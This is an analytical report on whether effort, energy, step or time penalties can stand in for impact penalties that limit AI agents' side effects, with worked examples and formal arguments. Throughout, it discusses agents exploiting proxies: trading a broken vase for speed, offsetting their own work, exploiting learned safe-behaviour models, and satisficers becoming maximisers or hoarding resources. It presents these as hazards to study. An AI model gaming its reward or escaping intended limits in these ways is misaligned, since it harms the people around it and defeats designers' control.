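# Effort and energy penalties as a stand-in for low-impact behaviour in AI agents

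## What effort penalties and impact penalties measure

An effort penalty lowers an AI agent's score according to how much energy, motor torque, time, steps or computation it uses. An impact penalty lowers the score according to how much the agent changes its surroundings. Engineers who train robots routinely use effort penalties, usually to spare the motors and battery. Impact penalties come from AI safety research and are much harder to define. An agent that does less will often disturb its surroundings less, so an effort penalty might serve as a stand-in for an impact penalty.

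The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes an office-cleaning robot that can work faster by knocking over a vase. The designer gave the robot points for removing mess but didn't think to include the vase in the score. Breaking it therefore loses no points, and the robot has reason to do so for even the smallest gain in speed. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and an office contains too many things it could damage to list in advance.

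*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into two parts. One part concerns the task, and designers get it roughly right because the task is what they have in mind. The other concerns how to behave in the environment whatever the task is, and it is harder to specify because it has to cover everything else that could go wrong. An impact penalty (the paper's term is "regularizer") roughly approximates this second part. It relies on the observation that people have already arranged offices and kitchens to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to make things worse than better.

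In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the robot's control program. The state is a description of the world at one moment, including the dirt, the vase and the robot's own joints. At each time step the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer's formula computes from the state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The no-op is an action in which the agent does nothing for one step, as if it had been switched off.

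A side effect is a change that the agent makes to its surroundings and that the task did not require. In an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent has to get from A to B, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent can walk around the vase, so breaking it is a side effect. Broken eggs are not a side effect of making an omelette, because the agent cannot make one without breaking eggs. Lindner and colleagues narrow the term further, to harm that would remain even if training found the best possible policy for the reward as written. Their definition excludes the damage when a half-trained robot flails and hits the vase. This distinction matters because an effort penalty might well stop the flailing without removing the incentive to take the shortest path through the vase.

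### Two objectives

With an effort penalty, the agent's score at time step $t$ is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - w \cdot e(a_t).$$

With an impact penalty, in the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, it is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

In both objectives, $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In the effort objective, $e(a_t)$ is the effort the action takes. In the impact objective, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, and $d$ is a deviation measure, which expresses the difference between the two states as a number. The penalty weights $w$ and $\beta$ set how much task reward the agent loses per unit of effort or impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already used the same form for a whole plan, $U = u - \mu R$, and advised bounding the goal term $u$ above so that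 no enormous gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

An effort penalty depends on the agent's action and, in some versions, on the motion of its body. The surroundings affect it only through resistance. For example, a heavy cabinet raises the torque a robot needs to move it, but a vase on the edge of a table barely does. The deviation measure $d$ depends on the state of the world, so two actions that take the same effort can lead to very different values of $d$.

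Designers penalize effort in several ways. The simplest in robotics is a penalty on the sum of squared joint torques. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) justifies this penalty as a way to protect the joint actuators from damage and save energy, since torque is proportional to electric current. An energy penalty is based on mechanical power, which is torque times joint velocity. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a single power term because one weight was easier to tune than three separate weights for torque, velocity and acceleration. Other designers penalize the size of the action or, as in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), the squared change from one action to the next, which discourages jerky control. A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every move until the task is done.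 For software agents, the equivalent is a penalty on computation or on calls to outside tools, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites training methods that build the number of calls into the reward.

The difference between effort and impact is clearest under time pressure, when the faster route does more damage. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side of a room. The straight path takes 6 steps and breaks a vase, and the path around the vase takes 8. Each step subtracts $w$ points, and standing still subtracts nothing. The straight path scores $10 - 6w$ and the detour $10 - 8w$, so the straight path scores higher at every positive $w$. Once $w$ passes 10/6, both scores are negative and the best policy is to stay put, so no value of $w$ makes the robot walk around the vase. If $w$ is 1 and an impact penalty subtracts $\beta$ points once for breaking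 the vase, the straight path scores $4 - \beta$ and the detour 2, so the robot takes the detour for any $\beta$ above 2. Ignoring the step penalty, an omelette worth 10 points is still worth making if breaking the eggs also subtracts $\beta$ points, as long as $\beta$ is below 10.

The result in this example depends on the vase standing on the shortest path. If the vase were in a corner, the same step penalty would protect it, because wandering into corners lowers the agent's score. The forum entry *impact regularization* describes a similar problem without an explicit penalty. If reward loses value with time, the best policy for crossing a room makes a mess as it sprints. How often objects lie on the shortest path rather than off it is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a warehouse, a kitchen and a computer network.

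### Baselines, deviation measures and their faults

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) defines a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. Applying this definition requires a default world to compare with, a way to measure the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the default world and the measure are separate choices, and that each can go wrong on its own.

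An impact penalty could compare the cleaning robot's office with any of three baselines. The starting state is the office when the robot was switched on. The inaction baseline is the office as it would be now if the robot had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is the office as it would be if the robot had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing. This last comparison misses delayed effects unless the designer extends it. If the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. The calculation therefore has to simulate what happens after that action and after doing nothing instead, with the robot idle from then on, to find out in which case the vase breaks.

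All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. That is often true for a robot that sweeps floors, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it is not for a robot carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where a no-op probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a driving agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the car crashes in the baseline anyway. An effort penalty has a related weakness, because letting go of the box or the steering wheel takes no effort.

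The deviation measure can be as crude as a distance between two descriptions of the world, but the result then depends heavily on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which a designer can represent as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Another measure is how hard it would be to get from the present state back to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures how many other states have become harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how far the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

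Poor choices in the design of an impact penalty produce three faults, one of which is interference. If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent loses points for changes that other people cause, so it gains by preventing them. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, it would take a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it.

The inaction baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent collects its reward and then gains more by undoing its own work. For example, a robot that earns points for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, where it would have broken, then puts the vase back on the belt.

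An impact penalty's insensitivity to the amount of damage comes from its deviation measure. If any irreversible change raises the penalty to its maximum, further damage adds nothing, so a robot that has broken one of a hundred vases has no incentive to spare the rest.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes offsetting, including some that is useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the wind can then knock over a vase, the agent ought to close the door behind it, but it was already penalised for the vase when it opened the door, and closing it does not reduce that penalty. They conclude that no existing baseline separates wanted from unwanted offsetting. Unwanted offsetting by a much more powerful agent can do serious harm. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on the design of advanced AI, describes a system that cures cancer and then keeps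 the world's death rate where it was.

An effort penalty has the advantage of needing no baseline. Putting the vase back on the belt takes energy, so the penalty discourages offsetting. It also gives the agent no reason to interfere with other people's business, though it gives no reason to refrain if interfering takes no extra effort. It is a poor measure of the size of an impact, because shoving over a shelf of a hundred vases can take little more effort than knocking over one.

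### The penalty weight

Both kinds of penalty need a weight, and even a good measure can fail if the weight is badly chosen. Lindner and colleagues note that too small a weight fails to prevent side effects and too large a weight stops the agent from doing its job. Designers often begin with a large weight and lower it until the agent starts to work, but the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

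Even a well-chosen penalty weight can lower task performance. In the simulated worlds of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), an impact penalty during training almost always did so. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a similar trade-off with language-model agents that could grant favours that harmed an absent team. A penalty on those favours cut the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Any comparison between effort and impact penalties therefore has to include both the damage and the work left undone.

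### Three claims

The proposal to use effort as a stand-in for impact contains three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Effort penalties reduce side effects.
2. Effort penalties make behaviour more predictable.
3. Effort penalties can replace an impact penalty.

To test whether an effort penalty reduces side effects, an experimenter has to train the same agent under several effort weights and measure damage with a metric that is not part of the reward. The agents have to be compared at equal task performance, because a robot can avoid damage by standing still. The experimenter should also check whether the penalty changed the best policy or only reduced the clumsiness of an agent that had not fully learned the task.

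Predictability is separate from low impact, since a robot that drives through a vase on the same route every morning is still predictable. Effort penalties might plausibly make an agent more predictable, because many arm movements earn the same task reward and a penalty on torque rules most of them out. *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023) penalised torque, joint acceleration and changes in joint targets to get smoother motion. Smoothness is only one sense of predictability. Amodei and colleagues suggest another, in which an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions, and they guess that actions with many side effects would make the goal harder to infer.

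The replacement claim is the strongest. It can fail even if the claim about side effects is true, because an energy penalty could halve the number of broken vases and still not discourage the worst accidents. Amodei and colleagues, discussing a different measure, describe an agent that can cut the power to a million houses by pressing a button, which takes no more effort than pressing any other button. Physical measures can do better if they cover more than the agent. *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes keeping entropy production in the whole local region close to what it would be if the system did not act. This is an impact penalty with a physical measure of deviation, though, because it compares the world with a baseline, so its success would not show that penalising an agent's own effort is enough. Robot designers do not rely on effort penalties alone.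 The rewards in *Bridging the Gap*, *Synaptic motor adaptation* and the work on wheeled-legged robots all combine penalties for torque or abrupt movement with a separate penalty for collisions or unwanted contacts, although the contact penalties may protect the robot as much as anything it bumps into.

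## Formal arguments on when low effort means low impact

Suppose an object blocks a robot's path across a room. Walking around it adds 2 m to the route and, at 30 J per metre, takes 60 J. Pushing it out of the way takes $\mu m g d$ joules, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ is 9.81 m/s², and $d$ is the distance pushed. With friction of 0.4 and a distance of 2 m, pushing a 20 kg crate takes about 157 J. Pushing a 1 kg vase takes about 8 J, but the vase falls over and breaks. These numbers are illustrative. Here and below, derivations with no named source are original to this report.

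An energy penalty with weight $w$ subtracts $60w$ for the detour, $157w$ for pushing the crate and $8w$ for pushing the vase. The robot walks around the crate and pushes through the vase at every positive $w$, because the weight multiplies all three numbers equally. Pushing a 7.6 kg object takes 60 J, the same as the detour, so the robot would walk around a 10 kg bag of sand but shove aside a 2 kg laptop. If waxing the floor lowers the friction coefficient to 0.1, pushing the crate takes only 39 J, and the robot pushes the crate too.

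The energy penalty protects heavy objects, which may be nearly everything in some warehouses. But it depends on how much an object resists, not on what the object is worth. An impact penalty would save the vase only if it subtracted more than $52w$ for breaking it.

### Charging by the step

The step penalty in Section 1 had the same fault, for a task worth 10 points. Suppose instead that the task reward is $R$, for any $R$, the direct route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, the detour takes 6 steps, and each step subtracts $c$.

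| Policy | Step penalty only | Step penalty and impact penalty $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | $R - 4c$ | $R - 4c - \beta$ |
| Detour | $R - 6c$ | $R - 6c$ |
| Stay put | $0$ | $0$ |

As before, any $c$ above zero makes the agent prefer breaking the vase to taking the detour, the impact penalty $\beta$ must exceed $2c$ to reverse that preference, and the agent does nothing once $4c$ exceeds $R$. The agent prefers the detour to staying put only if $R$ exceeds $6c$, whatever the value of $\beta$. If $c$ lies between $R/6$ and $R/4$, no impact penalty can produce the detour. The agent breaks the vase when $\beta$ is below $R - 4c$ and stays put when $\beta$ is above it.

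A step penalty makes the impact penalty $\beta$ harder to set, because $\beta$ also has to be small enough that the agent still makes the omelette in the example from Krakovna and colleagues. If the omelette is worth 12 points and takes 5 steps at a penalty of $c$ each, and breaking the eggs subtracts $\beta$, then $\beta$ has to lie between $2c$ and $12 - 5c$. That range is 2 to 7 at $c = 1$ and 3 to 4.5 at $c = 1.5$, and no value works once $c$ is above about 1.7.

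Discounting, which makes later rewards worth less, can discourage a detour as strongly as an explicit step penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 10 on arrival is worth 8.1 points by the direct route and 7.4 by the detour, so the agent gains about 0.8 points by breaking the vase.

### The case for an energy budget

The best argument for using effort as a stand-in for low impact starts from the fact that breaking, bending and bruising all take energy. Suppose an agent never does more than $\kappa$ units of harm per joule that it transfers to its surroundings. An agent with a budget of $B$ joules can then do at most $\kappa B$ units of harm.

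An energy penalty gives a similar guarantee without a fixed budget. Standing still scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero, and its penalty $wE$, where $w$ is the penalty weight and $E$ is its energy use, cannot exceed its task reward. If that reward is at most $R$, the policy uses at most $R/w$ joules and does at most $\kappa R / w$ units of harm. The argument requires a cap on the task reward, which Armstrong and Levinstein recommended for a different reason. It doesn't require a list of fragile objects, and it covers kinds of damage that the designer never thought of.

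But the limit can be too loose to help, because the most fragile valuable object in the room sets $\kappa$. Suppose a 2 J tap can break a vase, and the breakage counts as 100 units of harm. Then $\kappa$ is at least 50, and the limit for a robot taking the 60 J detour is at least 3,000 units, or thirty vases, although the detour harms nothing. To guarantee that the robot breaks no vase, the designer would have to keep its energy use below 2 J, which is enough to walk about 7 cm.

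Most of that looseness disappears if the designer penalizes only the energy the robot transfers to other objects, not the energy it uses to walk. The detour then carries no penalty and hitting the vase carries a penalty of $8w$, so the robot walks around it. Contact-energy limits for machines that work near people rest on a similar idea. But penalizing what the robot does to other objects is already close to an impact penalty with zero contact as the baseline. The measure is still crude, since it penalizes opening a door in the same way as denting it.

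Both versions fail when a small effort can release energy stored in the surroundings. A 0.2 J nudge can tip a 1 kg vase off a shelf 1.5 m high, and the fall releases about 15 J, more than seventy times what the robot supplied. Releasing the handbrake of a 1,200 kg car on a 5-degree slope takes a few joules, and the car gains up to about 20,000 J over the next 20 m. The robot's own body also stores energy. If a 50 kg robot topples from a height of 0.8 m, it delivers up to about 390 J with its motors off.

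The designer could replace $B$ with $B + S$, where $S$ is all the energy that the agent's actions could release. In a nearly empty room with everything on the floor, $S$ is close to zero and the argument still works. Twenty vases on the shelf add nearly 300 J, and a gas pipe adds far more than any budget that would let the robot do useful work. Computing $S$ also requires knowing what is in the room and what would happen to it, which effort penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

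Signals cause a worse failure, as with the button in section 1 that cuts the power to a million houses. Spoken orders and typed commands have the same problem. A command that deletes one file can differ by a single character from one that deletes a whole directory. The harm depends on what wires, programs and people do in response, so no physical constant $\kappa$ exists. An agent can also use signals to get others to do its work while using almost no energy itself.

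### Effort as divergence from the passive dynamics

Effort can also be defined as how far the agent pushes events away from the course they would have taken anyway, which sounds much more like impact than energy use does. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced a class of control problems with this penalty, and *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) showed how it relates to systems that move continuously. Todorov wanted to compute good actions faster and was not writing about safety.

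The passive dynamics $p(x' \mid x)$ give the probability that state $x$ turns into state $x'$ when the agent exerts no control. In a grid they are usually a random walk. The agent doesn't choose from a list of actions. It chooses new probabilities $u(x' \mid x)$ directly, and at each step it pays

$$q(x) + \sum_{x'} u(x' \mid x) \log \frac{u(x' \mid x)}{p(x' \mid x)}.$$

The first term is a state cost, which sets how undesirable each state is. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the controlled and the passive dynamics, which is zero only when the agent leaves the dynamics unchanged. Todorov interprets the divergence as an average price. Before each transition, the agent sets a price for each possible next state, positive for states it has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. It then pays the price of the state that occurs.

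His coin example shows the trade-off. Heads has a state cost of 1, tails has a state cost of 0, and the coin is fair if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can choose any bias, and the best one gives heads a probability of 0.27. The expected state cost is then 0.27 and the divergence about 0.11, for a total of 0.38, compared with 0.5 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for ruling out heads.

In continuous systems this cost turns into the penalty on squared control that engineers already use. Take a one-dimensional system with control $u$, a factor $b$ that converts control into movement, and noise of size $\sigma$ that acts through the same factor. Over a short interval $h$ the control shifts the expected position by $hbu$. The noise spreads the position with variance $h\sigma^2 b^2$, with or without control. The divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared shift divided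 by twice the variance:

$$\frac{(hbu)^2}{2h\sigma^2 b^2} = \frac{h u^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Under these assumptions, a penalty on squared motor commands is therefore a penalty on deviation from what would have happened without the agent. This result is the strongest formal support for using effort penalties as a stand-in for low impact.

The result linking low effort to low impact applies to squared input, which is not energy in joules. *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems*, a neuroscience paper, shows that for linear systems with noise, twice the divergence between controlled and uncontrolled behaviour equals the expected squared input, scaled by the noise and added up over time. *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge* cautions that physics would more naturally use the work needed to move the system between states, and that the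 divergence has no settled physical meaning of that kind. A robot that holds a box in place does no work on the box, but it applies torque the whole time. An energy penalty on torque times velocity doesn't penalise this, while a penalty on squared torque does.

### Why the divergence ignores harm

The factor $b$ cancels in the formula above. For an object that the agent pushes, $b$ is one divided by the mass, so the same push gets the same penalty whether it acts on the vase or the crate. The vase picks up twenty times the speed, but noise also moves a lighter object more, and the formula counts only the shift relative to the noise. The penalty also depends on the surroundings. Todorov lists as a limitation that control is heavily penalised when noise is small. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the penalty for the same push, so the push counts as a large action in a still room and a small one in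 a draughty room, even though it breaks the vase in both.

The discrete version has a more basic problem. The divergence depends only on probabilities, so it stays the same if someone swaps the labels on two equally likely states. Suppose a draught gives a vase an even chance of falling, and the agent makes sure it falls. The divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.7. Suppose people leave ten books on a shelf in random order, and the agent makes sure they end up in alphabetical order. There are about 3.6 million orders, so the divergence is about 15. Alphabetising the books is therefore more than twenty times as large an action as breaking the vase, by this measure.

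Only the state cost $q$ can give the vase extra weight in the agent's objective. Todorov showed that the best policy gives each next state a probability proportional to its passive probability times $\exp(-v)$, where $v$ is the expected total cost from that state onward. If $q$ leaves out the vase, a next state with a broken vase and one with a whole vase have the same $v$ whenever they are equally useful for the task. The agent then breaks the vase exactly as often, relative to leaving it whole, as the passive dynamics would.

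This is especially awkward in a grid where the passive dynamics move the agent at random. Moving with certainty to one of a square's four neighbours costs $\log 4$, about 1.4, whether or not that neighbour contains a vase. For a fixed route, the control cost is therefore an ordinary step penalty of 1.4. The 4-step route through the vase costs 5.5, and the 6-step detour costs 8.3. Todorov used the framework to find shortest paths by assigning a large constant state cost everywhere except at the destination, so that the bounded control costs became negligible by comparison.

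The designer could choose passive dynamics in which the robot stands still and the vase never falls by itself. The framework doesn't allow transitions that have zero probability under the passive dynamics, so the agent could not break the vase. It also could not make an omelette, since that would have zero probability too. To let the agent work, the designer has to give useful outcomes some probability under the passive dynamics and harmful ones little or none. That amounts to specifying which outcomes are harmful, which is the work an impact penalty was meant to avoid.

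Comparing probabilities has an advantage in chaotic environments. Lindner and colleagues note that almost any movement in such an environment changes the later weather, so an impact penalty that compares the real world with one simulated baseline would penalise every action. The probability of rain next month is nearly the same whether or not the robot crosses the room, so the divergence would be very small. Lindner and colleagues also argue that a deviation measure needs some notion of value, since people don't mind an agent that slightly alters the weather but would mind one that caused a hurricane. Their criticism also applies to current impact penalties. Relative reachability and AUP at least respond to lost options, so they penalise smashing a vase more than moving it, but the KL divergence has no equivalent of this.

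*Learning Impact in RL*, a forum post that cites Todorov's framework, proposed training a model with one part for the passive dynamics and another for the agent's contribution, which a designer could then penalise. The post's author doubted that this was satisfactory for safety. The discussion underneath pointed out that impact can arrive long after the action, that a poor description of the world can hide it, and that an agent might create other agents whose effects the model would miss. A penalty that adds up divergence over a whole run makes the first problem less serious, but the other two remain.

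### Small divergence and large harm

A limit on divergence can limit harm in some settings. If the worst possible harm is $H$, Pinsker's inequality implies that an agent whose behaviour diverges from the default by $D$ raises expected harm by at most $H\sqrt{D/2}$. With $D = 0.02$, the increase is at most a tenth of $H$. This is a useful guarantee in a room with one vase, but in a power grid's control room a tenth of the worst possible harm would still be a disaster.

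*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when there is no practical worst case. It studies the training of language models, where a common method penalises KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. Its first theorem shows that for any quantity with a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning one in which extreme values are not very rare, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily small divergence from the first and an arbitrarily large average. Its second theorem shows that when the tail is light, a small divergence permits only a small change in the average.

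Their theorem is about reward, but it also applies to harm. Suppose that under the default, the chance of harm above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which gives an average harm of 2. An agent that raises the chance of harm above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 200 brings the average to about 12, at a divergence of 0.04. If it instead raises the chance of harm above 1,000,000 to one in 200,000, the average is the same but the divergence is only 0.00007. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. An agent would need a reason to choose one, such as a task reward that rises along with the risk. Kwa and colleagues did not measure harm. The open-source reward models they sampled mostly looked light-tailed, but they expected that future ones might not be.

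Divergence in actions can also understate divergence in outcomes. Suppose an agent turns left at a junction where the default is equally likely to turn left or right, and then behaves exactly like the default for the next 999 steps. Its average divergence per step is about 0.0007, but it spends the whole run in a different part of the building. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalising divergence in the states an agent visits, using a different formula from KL. They compared penalties on actions and on states in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in language-model training. In all four, the penalty on states gave better results on the true objective, which the agents did not see in training. Effort penalties are of the weaker kind, because they depend on what the agent does at each step and not on where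 it ends up.

All of this assumes that the designer knows the default. In practice, a system would have to learn it from data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that an agent can exploit a learned model of safe behaviour, because the model gives some probability to strange actions that it has too little evidence to rule out. The paper recommends a pessimistic model, which gives little or no probability to anything a trusted person might never do. But such a model may rule out every action, including doing the task.

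### Careful behaviour also takes effort

In the cases so far, the agent has done harm because the harmful route took little effort. An effort penalty also discourages the extra actions that prevent harm. A 50 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 25 J of kinetic energy. If it brakes at a doorway and waits two seconds to check whether anyone is coming, it needs another 25 J to get back up to speed. With an energy weight $w$ and a time penalty of $c$ per second, the stop adds about $25w + 2c$ to the total penalty.

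Suppose there is someone behind the door on one crossing in a hundred, and a collision does harm $H$. Stopping prevents $H/100$ of expected harm. If the task reward doesn't include this harm and there is no effort penalty, the robot gets the same reward whether or not it stops, so training could produce either behaviour. Any positive penalty on energy or time then makes stopping the lower-reward choice. If the reward does include the harm, the robot stops only when $H/100$ exceeds $25w + 2c$, so a heavier effort penalty makes it stop less often.

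An effort penalty also discourages wanted offsetting, such as tidying up, along with the unwanted kind. In the shopping example from Lindner and colleagues, the agent loses points for the extra action of closing the front door. If the vase has already broken and the broom is 5 m away, fetching the broom takes 300 J, far more than the 8 J it took to break the vase, so the robot leaves the pieces on the floor.

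Speed is the main exception, and there the type of effort penalty matters. Suppose the robot accelerates to speed $v$, crosses a distance $d$ and loses its kinetic energy when it stops. If the energy for walking depends only on distance, the part of its cost that depends on speed is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} w m v^2 + \frac{c\,d}{v},$$

which is lowest when $v^3 = cd/(wm)$. For a 50 kg robot crossing 4 m, with $w = 0.01$ and $c = 0.5$, the best speed is about 1.6 m/s, and the robot carries 63 J into anything it hits. Doubling the energy weight slows it to 1.3 m/s and 40 J. Doubling the charge for time speeds it up to 2 m/s and 100 J. Todorov used the same kind of trade-off in a simulated car that has to park on a hill, where one constant sets how much time matters relative to control effort. An energy penalty can therefore make collisions gentler while a step penalty makes them harder, so calling both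 "effort" hides a difference that matters for safety.

An energy penalty can also encourage care when an accident would use extra energy. If tripping over a cable forces the robot to spend 200 J getting up, the penalty gives it a reason to watch for cables. But it gives the robot no reason to avoid things it can step on without using extra energy, such as a sheet of paper or a sleeping cat's tail.

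### What the proxy needs

The examples in this section come down to whether effort and impact rank the agent's options in the same order. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the agent can find, let $E(\pi)$ be the effort that policy $\pi$ takes, and let $I(\pi)$ be its impact. The proxy works if, for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ that do the task equally well,

$$E(\pi) \le E(\pi') \implies I(\pi) \le I(\pi').$$

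When the condition holds, the policy with the least effort also has the least impact at that level of task performance. It holds when the crate is in the way, because going around the crate takes less energy than pushing it and also disturbs less, but it fails when the vase is in the way.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied a closely related condition for reward functions in general. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. A simplified reward of 1 point per room never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the simplified reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two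 rooms combined.

Their main result is discouraging for any proxy. If the agent may choose at random among its options, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them ranks all policies equally. For example, suppose three policies take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort and have impacts of 1, 2 and 10, so the orders match. An agent that follows the first policy 55% of the time and the third 45% of the time uses 1.9 units of effort on average, less than the second policy, but its average impact is about 5, compared with 2. With this kind of mixing, the orders still match only if impact increases linearly with effort.

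Skalse and colleagues also proved that, for any finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies are unhackable. They describe their definition as conservative, since a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, even if the agent would never adopt either. For a robot that chooses among a few fixed routes, a designer could check every pair by hand. Learning agents have far more possible policies, and Skalse and colleagues point out that nobody can assume training will end at the best one, so checking only that policy isn't enough.

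A designer usually judges the match between effort and impact from the behaviour seen so far. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective under some ordinary way of behaving, and they show that the correlation can break down once training optimises the proxy. In their traffic simulation, average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short commutes while cars drive in a typical human way, but a controller trained to raise average speed ends up with longer total commutes than the policy it started from. Similarly, among robots that only drive around a room, those that use less energy may well bump into fewer things. If the designer adds an arm that reaches the shelf, $\Pi$ grows to include the 0.2 J nudge, and lower energy use no longer reliably goes with lower impact.

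## Arguments about very capable agents

Suppose someone asks an AI system to paint one car pink and scores it 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, but the system still has a reason to keep working, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. Its camera may be faulty, or somebody may repaint the car overnight. If it maximises its expected score, it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, however many resources the better plan takes. It might buy a second camera, paint a thousand spare cars or post guards around the garage. *Mild optimization*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that if one more unit of energy always slightly improves the chance of success, the system has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes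 the same problem in a talk about an agent that has to fill one cauldron.

An effort penalty looks more useful here than it did for the vase, because a thousand spare cars take a lot of extra effort for almost no extra score. If the penalty is a millionth of a point per car, the thousand cars subtract 0.001 points and add at most 0.0009.

### Mild optimisation

An agent asked to paint a car optimises mildly if it does the job well enough and then stops, without searching for the most extreme solution. A low-impact agent tries to change as little as possible besides the car, but it may use all its ability to do so, even looking for improvements in the twentieth decimal place of its impact score. If the impact penalty has even a subtle flaw, such a search is likely to find it. A mild agent searches less, so it is less likely to find the flaw. But mildness alone isn't enough, because an agent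 that isn't trying very hard could still pick a plan with enormous side effects. One recommendation on LessWrong is to combine mild optimisation, an impact penalty and a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve.

Giving an agent a threshold to meet does not ensure that it acts mildly. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score is at least, say, 0.95, which permits a modest plan but also an extreme one that scores 0.99999999. The agent could even meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. Stuart Armstrong made this point in a 2011 forum post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*.

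A quantiliser is harder to subvert. It starts from a default way of behaving, ranks possible plans by expected score, and picks at random from the top 1%, weighting each plan by its probability under the default. No plan can then be more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the default, so expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. If the default has a one in a million chance of building a powerful maximiser, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 10,000. According to LessWrong, this is the important feature, because a satisficer has no comparable reason to avoid building something stronger than itself. However, if good long-term outcomes are very unlikely under the default, the quantiliser will tend to fall short of them.

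Small risks also add up. A comment on *Laziness in AI*, a forum post that proposes penalising AI systems for hard work, describes an agent that has a 0.1% chance at each action of taking the next of ten steps towards a bomb. Assuming it never loses progress, its chance of finishing is almost zero after 1,000 actions, about 54% after 10,000 and 99.5% after 20,000. A designer therefore has to apply the hundredfold limit to the agent's behaviour over its whole working life, because a limit on each action alone would not prevent this build-up.

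### Penalising time

Linda Linsefors proposed a penalty on time in a 2019 post that LessWrong lists under mild optimisation. The agent chooses both a plan and a finishing time $T$, and it maximises

$$U(T) - \lambda T.$$

Here $U(T)$ is a score with an upper limit for the state of the world at time $T$, and the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$. Because of this limit, extra time eventually adds less than it subtracts, so the agent stops.

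Suppose the chance that the car is pink after $T$ hours of work is $1 - e^{-T}$. The agent gains from working longer while this chance rises faster than $\lambda$ per hour, so it stops when $e^{-T} = \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it stops after about 4.6 hours with a 0.99 chance of success, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ after 2.3 hours with a 0.9 chance. Under this penalty, no agent gains by working longer than the range of $U$ divided by $\lambda$, which is 100 hours at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 10 hours at $\lambda = 0.1$.

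Linsefors lets the agent choose $T$ because the designer doesn't know in advance when extra work will stop being worthwhile. She prefers time to an impact penalty because time is a single quantity and involves no judgement about what people value. She thinks an impact penalty without such judgements is almost impossible. One person replied to ask why AUP wouldn't count as such a penalty.

Another reply concerned how to set $\lambda$ safely, which gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. If an agent works a hundred times as fast as the original agent, its chance of success is $1 - e^{-100T}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it stops after about 5.5 minutes with a 0.9999 chance of success, having spent far less time than the original agent but done twice as much work. The weight that made the original agent mild therefore lets a more capable one keep pushing its chance of success closer to 1.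 An agent a hundred times slower than the original never starts.

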